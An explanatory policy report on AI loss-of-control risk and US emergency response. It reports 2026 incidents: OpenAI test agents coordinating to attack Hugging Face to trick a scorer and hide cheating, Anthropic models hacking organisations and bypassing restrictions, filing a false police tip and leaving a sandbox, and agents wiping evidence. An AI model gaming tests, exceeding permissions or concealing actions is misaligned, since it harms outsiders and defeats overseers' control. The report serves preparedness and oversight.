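| The agent misreads a number and orders 500 pumps instead of five | Ordinary malfunction |
| The agent opens a second account so that it can keep ordering if staff block the first | Power-seeking |
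| Staff block the agent, but it goes on ordering from accounts they can't find | Loss of control |

The utility's bills might look much the same in all four cases, so investigators would need the agent's records to know whether to call the police, fix the software or search for hidden accounts.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Loss of control can result from misalignment or from a simple fault in a system that runs something important. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, therefore expect some danger to remain even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they want.

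Official definitions of loss of control vary widely. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines it to include any case in which an AI system acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope, which has already happened several times. The International AI Safety Report, by a large international group of experts, limits the term to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and no such case has occurred.

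### Why many goals might lead to seeking power

The main argument for expecting power-seeking AI is that the same things are useful for very different goals. Money, for example, helps both someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect vintage cars. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that a very capable system could preserve itself, protect its goals from change, gather resources and improve its own abilities as means to almost any end. It would not have to hate people or value power for its own sake.

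Suppose an agent can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that the top one requires it to keep running, in which case an agent that plans well would avoid the shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

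The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the worry into an argument with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated how likely each premise was to be true by 2070 if the earlier ones were.

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
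| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering every estimate by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising them all by ten (with the last capped at 100%) gives almost 13%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

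Critics mostly dispute the inference that an AI system will seek power because power would be useful to it. Developers train a model on many examples of the behaviour they want, which could include accepting shutdown, rather than picking its goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that even random goals would produce only weak tendencies, such as keeping options open, and he found no general tendency to acquire resources. Seeking power also takes time and carries risks, so it doesn't help an agent with a narrow, short-term task such as booking a flight.

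These objections seriously weaken the claim that every capable system will seek power. Some systems still could, because training is imperfect and developers increasingly give agents long, difficult tasks for which extra access is useful. The behavior of real agents that get stuck on such tasks is better evidence than either side's theory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on separate hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and five days later OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, according to *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026).

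*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, a group that tests AI models, examined the reasons the agents wrote down while working out what to do. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They soon found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not built that check, so they did not need the attack to cheat.

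A shorter summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026) lists some less common motives. Some agents tried to get the answers to particular tasks, and others tried to get login credentials or computing infrastructure that the group could share. The agents also cooperated to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

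The agents rarely showed any intention of deceiving people, as opposed to the scorer, but they almost never thought of telling anyone what was happening. Platformer reported that METR's search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and mostly studied records from July 7 to 13. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that there was so much material they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent misled them but can't be sure. Events outside those dates also matter, since OpenAI had seen signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

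### Anthropic's reports

Days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. In September Anthropic blamed two recurring faults. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further cases, some on federal, state and local agency websites. Claude had exploited simple software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to data. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of this behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task.

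The tip in Fortune's headline concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police form and wrote that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, and called the delay "unacceptable".

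Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, which directed AI companies to secure their systems (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)). The company also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Government testers have had similar accidents. According to an August report in Fortune (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

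### Whether the agents were seeking power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking power in the sense defined above, because they tried to gain access that OpenAI never meant them to have. Most did so only to pass a test, but that still counts as seeking power. The theoretical argument predicts that systems will seek access as a means to some other goal. The agents that sought shared credentials or infrastructure fit this prediction especially well, because those are useful for many tasks.

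These incidents are still far from what Carlsmith's later premises describe. The motives METR found were mostly about a test score, not lasting influence over people, and the agents' activity tapered off as their test runs ended. Getting around a restriction on data is a mild case of power-seeking. The Philadelphia tip wasn't power-seeking, because Claude stood to gain neither access nor influence by sending it.

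Some people object to calling such systems "rogue". One speaker quoted by Fortune said that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes a commentator named Gan, who thinks nobody should be surprised when an AI system that has a goal and can freely choose its methods does something unintended.

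Gan's explanation is probably right for many of these cases, but it isn't very reassuring, because companies sell agents so that customers can state a goal and leave the methods to the software. The claim that the agents simply did as they were told doesn't fit the OpenAI case well, because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

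### Degrees of loss of control

Even if Obernolte was right to call the Hugging Face break-in a loss of control, it matters how serious a loss it was. Stix and colleagues consider severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then distinguish three degrees:

- A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic cost is below the level at which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treat an event as national.
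- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

On what is publicly known about the damage, the break-in was a Deviation. So were the incidents Anthropic reported in October.

A harder case would be a fairly weak agent that copied itself onto 50,000 home computers and used a little electricity on each. The damage would be small, but the agent might be as difficult to remove as one that had caused a Bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so their chart would probably class this case as a Deviation, the lowest category. Planners should take it more seriously, because if the agent later became more capable, or another system made use of it, they would face a dangerous agent that was already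 widespread.

The scale has a similar gap at the top. If AI systems permanently took control but left people alive, the case wouldn't be Bounded, because nobody could contain them, but humanity wouldn't be extinct either. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not exact, and their study excludes the gradual loss of human influence.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran four Robot Insurgency games in 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

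In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Advice |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible including China |
| A runaway AI agent | Work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

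The president could not do all of this at once. If the president guessed wrong, the United States might mobilise against the country whose help it most needed. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

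Smith and colleagues report that the players prioritised three capabilities: experts who could quickly analyse an AI model and help trace an attack, probably in partnership with AI companies; more resilient infrastructure, with backups and secure communications; and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. The players thought the government could do little of this today, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

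The players' incompatible plans for China are a more useful result than their request for better attribution, because the scenario almost guaranteed that request. The plans suggest that a back channel to Beijing, which players in all four groups favoured, would be an inexpensive way to prepare for this kind of emergency.

The groups had less success with other questions. They wanted to attack the runaway agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the two groups that discussed what to tell the public, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

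### Seven indicators

An earlier warning would give officials more choices than the players had. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an approaching war, and propose seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals of its own while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important facts
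- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong in new situations
- drift, in which a system's behaviour gradually worsens after release.

The trouble is that, according to the report, researchers and users have already seen all seven in some form. An indicator that is always present gives no warning, so officials have to watch how often each one appears and how serious it is. The report provides six warning levels for this:

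| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with several indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, and the harm is large |

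The Hugging Face break-in, which happened five months after the report came out, doesn't fit the scale. It began in a controlled test, which points to level 1. But the agents attacked a real company, gained unauthorised access and tried to hide their cheating, which is closer to level 4. The levels are defined as if a controlled test can't affect outsiders. An updated version could add a criterion for whether an incident affected outsiders, wherever it began.

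### Detection, escalation and containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets out what governments and companies would have to do at each stage of an emergency. RAND published it a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and several of the weaknesses it identified have since appeared in real incidents.

Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Models may behave differently in a test than in real use, and open models may have no one monitoring them. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. They also recommend better tests and tracking of large computing resources.

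Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to act. The study found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends written procedures, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and possibly compulsory reporting. The Philadelphia case supports this advice, because news of the incident took eleven weeks to reach the police department it concerned. That incident did no damage, but a dangerous system could do a great deal of damage in that time.

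Containment means stopping the system from spreading or doing more harm. Firewalls and malware scanners are essential but may not be enough. Containment may also fail if the system gains control of many resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues advise developers to prepare fast, flexible measures in advance, but don't claim that anyone yet knows which measures would work.

### Three classes of containment

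Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses containment in more detail in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He observes that an AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, and that one operating globally would also need robots and factories. Responders can stop the system by cutting off these resources. But people depend on most of the same resources, so he divides the measures into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

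| Class | Measures | Harm from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating a system; shutting down at most one data centre | Local |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres; dividing or cutting networks; disabling robots | Severe economic damage and possible collapse of supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Catastrophic, with billions of people possibly losing medical care, food or water |

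How officials should use these measures depends on the cause. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, but none is working against its operators, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Such devices are relatively cheap and easy to reset. If a system is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe steps, each requiring approval from a higher level of government than the last. Officials would keep each step in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

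He suggests that officials move up a class when the incident does about as much damage as the stronger measures would. That rule works only if officials are sure of the cause and sure that the measures will succeed. Suppose a network shutdown costs $50 billion, there is a 50% chance that a runaway AI system is behind the attack, and if so, a 40% chance that the shutdown stops it. The shutdown is worth it only if stopping the system would prevent more than $250 billion of damage ($50 billion ÷ (0.5 × 0.4)). Better attribution would lower that figure, and so would hospitals and food suppliers that could keep working without the internet.

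It is hard to imagine any president ordering the class 2 measures. They make sense only if the alternative is something close to the end of human control over the world, and officials would need to be nearly certain of that when evidence was hardest to get. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that this is an important gap.

### Why shutting down a copied system could fail

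If an AI system runs in one data centre, staff can cut the power. Shutting it down is much harder once copies exist on many machines. Suppose responders remove each of 10,000 copies with 99.9% reliability. On average, ten survive. If the number of copies then doubles every day, there will be about 10,000 again in ten days.

Some of the machines would be in other countries, where American officials can't order a shutdown and would need help from governments that might suspect a trick. Cutting international networks would slow the spread, but it would also interrupt payments, deliveries and the communications responders rely on to coordinate. A complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, according to a RAND study by Michael Vermeer that Gruetzemacher cites.

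A successful shutdown could also be temporary. If inactive copies remained on some machines, the system might start again when officials restored power and networks. Officials would have to choose between keeping damaging restrictions and risking the system's return. Vermeer has discussed building other AI systems to hunt the runaway one or compete with it for computing power. These ideas are hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher notes that a system built to hunt another might need nearly as much freedom as its target.

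For now, the most capable models need expensive chips, which significantly limits where they could run if they escaped. Most of these chips are in large data centres whose owners are easy to find. A newly escaped system would probably depend on a few such data centres, and responders would have their best chance of containing it before it established itself elsewhere. Smaller models run on ordinary computers and could spread more widely, but each copy would be less capable.

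### The charge that it is speculation

In September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. More careful sceptics call the scenario speculative, and some good evidence supports them. Carlsmith reached his estimate by multiplying six guesses. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who want governments to take the danger seriously, wrote in February 2026 that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. The incidents since then began in tests and did no reported lasting damage on a national scale.

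Sceptics also worry that talk of runaway machines takes attention away from the companies that build and test them badly. That is a fair criticism of some headlines. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that calling minor events a loss of control will make officials ignore the term when they need it.

"Hoax" is nevertheless the wrong word for this danger, because OpenAI and Anthropic have reported early signs of it in their own products, which did some damage to their reputations. It is still uncertain whether the behaviour they reported could grow into a catastrophe. Either way, the cheaper preparations, such as working backups, would be useful against human hackers.

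### The case for prevention alone

Other critics think the danger is so great that planning for the aftermath is a waste of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not defeat a superintelligent system, so they must not build one. On this view, such a system would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, and the government would have no chance to use a contingency plan.

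Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, makes a more limited case for prevention. She told Axios that focusing only on making test environments more secure is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and may still be motivated to look for holes. She wants AI companies, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards and enforce them uniformly. METR has also called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to study how training produced the motives behind the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

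Developers can also slow down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from rules that stop companies racing one another, which would need government involvement. More simply, developers can give an agent only the access and permissions its task requires, as Stix and colleagues recommend. They can also have agents practise on copies of web pages. The Philadelphia police would not have received a false tip if Claude had been doing so instead of using the live internet.

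Gruetzemacher replies to the fatalists that preparation can turn some impossible situations into ones that people can survive, though with heavy losses. A power station with a physical switch that no software can override would remain under human control however clever the software was. Robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. These measures are sensible, but they would have to cover many systems in many countries, and a very capable AI system might persuade someone to press the switch for it.

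If Carlsmith's estimates are even roughly right, a disaster caused by power-seeking AI is more likely to be one that people survive and have to manage than one that permanently disempowers humanity. His first four estimates imply about a 13.5% chance of power-seeking AI causing more than $1 trillion of damage, and he thought that 60% of those cases would stop short of permanent disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that no playbook would help against a superintelligence that had already prepared for every response, but that is only one possibility.

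## How the agencies divide the work

After a hurricane, the governor of the affected state usually leads the response, FEMA coordinates federal help, and other agencies support them. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, installs generators. The leader decides what to do and is responsible for the result. The coordinator keeps everyone informed and prevents two agencies from sending trucks to the same town while another town gets none, but usually can't give the agencies orders. A supporting agency supplies staff, equipment or advice when asked.

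Officials can assign these roles years before a hurricane because they know what kind of emergency to expect. In an AI emergency, the right leader depends on who or what caused it, and officials may not know that for days. If criminals used an AI model to black out a city, the FBI would hunt for them. If a foreign government did it, the president would turn to intelligence agencies, diplomats and perhaps the military. If runaway AI agents did it, the people who knew the most about them would work for their developer. Dealing with the consequences would also take more than one agency, since the Energy Department would help restore power while health officials focused on hospitals.

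Under the 2016 cyber response plan, CISA, the FBI and intelligence officials work in parallel, so none of them has to wait for the others when the attacker is unknown. This is also a good design for AI emergencies, but the plan doesn't give anyone the separate job of examining or stopping an AI system.

### Which agency does what

| Function | Main federal agencies | Others who matter |
|---|---|---|
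| Warning | Intelligence agencies for foreign threats; CISA for infrastructure operators; Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for outbreaks | AI developers, security firms |
| Technical analysis of a model | CAISSI, with the TRAINS Taskforce; NSA | The model's developer |
| Attribution | FBI; Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The victim, the developer |
| Protecting infrastructure | CISA, with a specialist department for each sector | Owners and operators |
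| Public health | Department of Health and Human Services | State health departments, hospitals |
| Disaster relief | FEMA | Governors, the National Guard |
| Law enforcement | FBI and Justice Department; Federal Trade Commission for some misconduct by companies | State attorneys general, local police |
| Public communication | The White House or the agency leading the response | Governors, utilities, developers |

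Several of these functions are shared between agencies. The specialist agency for infrastructure depends on the sector: the Department of Energy covers power, the Treasury covers banks and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water. Attribution is split because the FBI needs evidence that would persuade a jury, while intelligence agencies give the president a judgement with a stated level of confidence. The two can disagree for a long time, as they did over the origin of COVID-19.

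The AI Action Plan gave NIST the lead in adding AI to the government's incident response methods. Ten months later, in May 2026, two NIST staff members gave a presentation subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space" (Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*), which suggests the work was still at an early stage.

CISA had started earlier, holding a four-hour tabletop exercise with companies in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* described it as a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. Participants looked for ways to share information and work together, and CISA published a playbook for that purpose in January 2025. The playbook is useful when someone attacks a company's AI system, but less so when the AI system is the attacker.

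### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs the group and leads it with three other officials. The four divided the work at their first formal meeting, on October 15.

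| Leader | Main job | Task on the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Carrying out the White House Accord, with the national cyber director |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of war for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |

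The other members include the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is probably February 12, 2027, because Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) counts the 120 days from October 15, when the leaders adopted the charter. Counted from Trump's announcement, the deadline would be February 1.

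Clayton has said the task force will also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). The October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). The task force is therefore planning around agencies' existing powers.

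The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third area puts AI systems that escape control back on the official agenda, after the June order left them out.

The choice of leaders is less reassuring. Kupor runs the government's personnel office, which can help agencies hire specialists but doesn't protect critical infrastructure. The members named in these reports don't include the heads of Homeland Security, which contains CISA and FEMA, or of Health and Human Services. They may still take part, and Kupor's committee will need them. A more basic problem is that the charter established the force for only 120 days. The force can write a playbook, but a permanent office has to keep it up to date and respond to emergencies after the force's term ends.

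### The White House Accord

Five days before he announced the force, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight. Each company promises to have internal controls that detect problems, to review its own risks, to bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and to have its board study the auditors' reports independently. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give people confidence that "the technology works in the way that we intend", and called the accord a start (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard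 ‘super intelligence’* (2026)).

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding". On December 3 the leaders of the task force and the companies set dates for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their outside auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

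Dates make the promises easier to check, but the audits still aren't independent, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. American companies had the same arrangement with their financial auditors until the Enron scandal, after which Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but safety and public trust also depend on working with the government and others.

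The accord would help emergency planners mainly through what auditors check. An auditor could ask a company to show that it can stop every running copy of an agent within a few minutes, and to say whom it would call in Washington if it couldn't. Planners would learn much less from an audit that covered only a model's behaviour before release.

### How the government would hear of an incident

Most early reports of a runaway AI system would have to come from its developer. Companies have begun to publish such reports. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But a voluntary framework depends on the company's willingness to disclose embarrassing incidents, and a public report may come too late for responders.

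On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed its models' actions on government websites, the Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The following week its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not say what the penalty would be. Michael is designing the system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

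States have set firmer deadlines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Electric utilities already have a much stricter federal duty.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers, at the force's demand | Federal government | "Immediately" |
| Frontier developers, under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
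| Frontier developers, under SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| Large frontier developers, under the RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident happened |
| Electric utilities | Energy Department | One hour for the most serious disturbances |

California's SB 53 has a narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether it qualified would depend largely on how one read the deception criterion. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

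Employees may raise concerns that their company doesn't report. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they do little for an engineer whose company has done something alarming but legal. CNAS therefore wants Congress to pass stronger protections for AI workers. Wasil and colleagues proposed a hotline, arguing that employees also need a number they can call in an emergency at any hour.

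Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn what a foreign laboratory or hacking group is doing before anyone reports it. They are much less able to watch American companies, which include most frontier developers, because the law limits spying at home. Victims are often the best source of information. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

### The fear of being sued

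A candid report describes what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that responders need this information, but so does anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. Threatening companies over late reports may make them report sooner, but it may also lead their lawyers to remove anything useful from the reports.

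The force discussed this problem on November 12, including how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Mercer (2026), relaying a Reuters story in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, describes a discussion, not an adopted rule. But *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (Ketan, 2026), a post on a software company's website, reports that the force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months. A summary of a Center for Strategic and International Studies update on Newsroom America also refers to recommendations about liability, so the force probably made some. However, a recommendation to agencies can't stop private lawsuits.

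The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats with each other or the government. It expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. If it lapses, utilities will have a new legal reason to be cautious about sharing information while the government is asking them to share more.

### What counts as an incident

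On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident". People need a shared definition to report incidents consistently. According to Hoefer's summary, an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but it belongs in another category if someone hijacked the agent with a hidden instruction.

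The guidance separates cases in which the AI system causes the problem from ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target, though an event can be both. It also defines a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and sets up channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. Companies should keep logs that nobody can alter, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

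One of Anthropic's cases fits the definition well. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. The model had left the practice environment meant to contain it, although nobody had hacked it.

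Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames such failures on faulty test environments, which developers could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. More reporting would help show which faults keep recurring. Thallam suggests that Congress could create a reporting system.

### The Philadelphia tip as a test

The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police did no damage, which makes it a good small test of these rules. Anthropic took roughly ten weeks to detect the tip, in late September, and told the police about it nearly 12 weeks after Claude sent it.

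A reporting deadline would have affected only the last part of the delay. Anthropic would probably have met SB 53's 15-day deadline, and the tip wasn't serious enough for that rule to apply anyway. A 72-hour rule that covered such cases would have saved perhaps a week. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring to save the other ten weeks. The government could reasonably ask companies to report how long they took to detect each incident, since that figure shows how much warning anyone can expect.

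The tip might not be a control incident under the federal definition. Claude's instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms, so it is debatable whether Claude broke through any control. A company that read the definition strictly could decide not to report a similar case. The guidance should probably cover any significant action that reaches an outsider without the operator intending it, even if the operator hadn't prohibited it.

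The case also shows that notifying federal officials, as Michael's system is meant to do, isn't enough. Someone would still have to call the police department, hospital or water company concerned. CISA's regional staff could call infrastructure operators. For everyone else, the simplest rule is that the developer calls the victim when it calls the government.

### The first 72 hours of an invented blackout

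Suppose three million people in four states lose power on a winter evening, and engineers can't immediately explain the damage to the equipment.

**Hours 0 to 20.** Grid operators cut the affected area off from its neighbours to stop the failure spreading, and start restoring power. The utility reports to the Energy Department within an hour. Governors open shelters and ask FEMA for help, while health officials find out which hospitals are low on generator fuel. Around the sixth hour, engineers discover that someone sent false commands to the substations. The utility calls CISA and the FBI, and the agencies form a joint coordination group under the 2016 cyber plan. The FBI wants to copy the damaged computers as evidence before the utility wipes and restarts them, and the group has to decide how long the utility will wait.

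In a long power failure, the utility leads the repairs and governors lead the relief, while federal agencies coordinate and provide support. The written basis for this is public and includes an annex on such failures that FEMA published in 2017. Utilities also practise restoring the grid.

Between hours 20 and 40, analysts find that the commands passed through servers that a foreign state's hackers have used before. The National Security Council meets, and the president takes over the main decision from the coordination group. Officials now discuss retaliation as well as repairs. Someone tells a reporter which country is suspected.

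The suspicion is reasonable. Suppose officials initially thought a foreign attack was four times as likely as one by runaway agents, and ignored other possibilities. If the servers are five times as likely to turn up in a foreign attack as in one by runaway agents, the odds of a foreign attack rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. But runaway agents looking for poorly protected machines could have taken over the same servers.

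**Hours 40 to 72.** Staff at an AI company discover that several hundred agents have left a test environment and are running on rented computers. The agents' records contain commands that match those sent to the substations. If such a match is 90 times as likely when agents are responsible as when the attack is foreign, this evidence from one company outweighs everything the intelligence agencies found. The odds of a foreign attack fall from 20:1 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

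The company has to decide whom to call. The force wants to hear immediately, but SB 53 would give the company 24 hours, until hour 64, and its lawyers may want to use that time because people have died in the cold. Suppose the company calls its usual contact at CAISSI at hour 42. CAISSI and the NSA then have to confirm that the records are genuine, and somebody has to tell the president, who may be about to act.

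The people who can find and stop the agents should now take over responsibility from those planning a response to a foreign government. The developer can shut down its own computers, but other copies are running on machines rented by customers of several cloud companies. One of those companies is abroad, perhaps in the country that American officials have just accused. The utility needs to know whether the agents could get back in if it reconnects its control system. Someone also has to tell the public that the first explanation was wrong.

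| Decision | Who would probably make it | Published plan |
|---|---|---|
| How to restore power | Utility and grid operators | Yes |
| Where to send relief | Governors, with FEMA | Yes |
| Who investigates the intrusion | FBI, alongside CISA | Yes |
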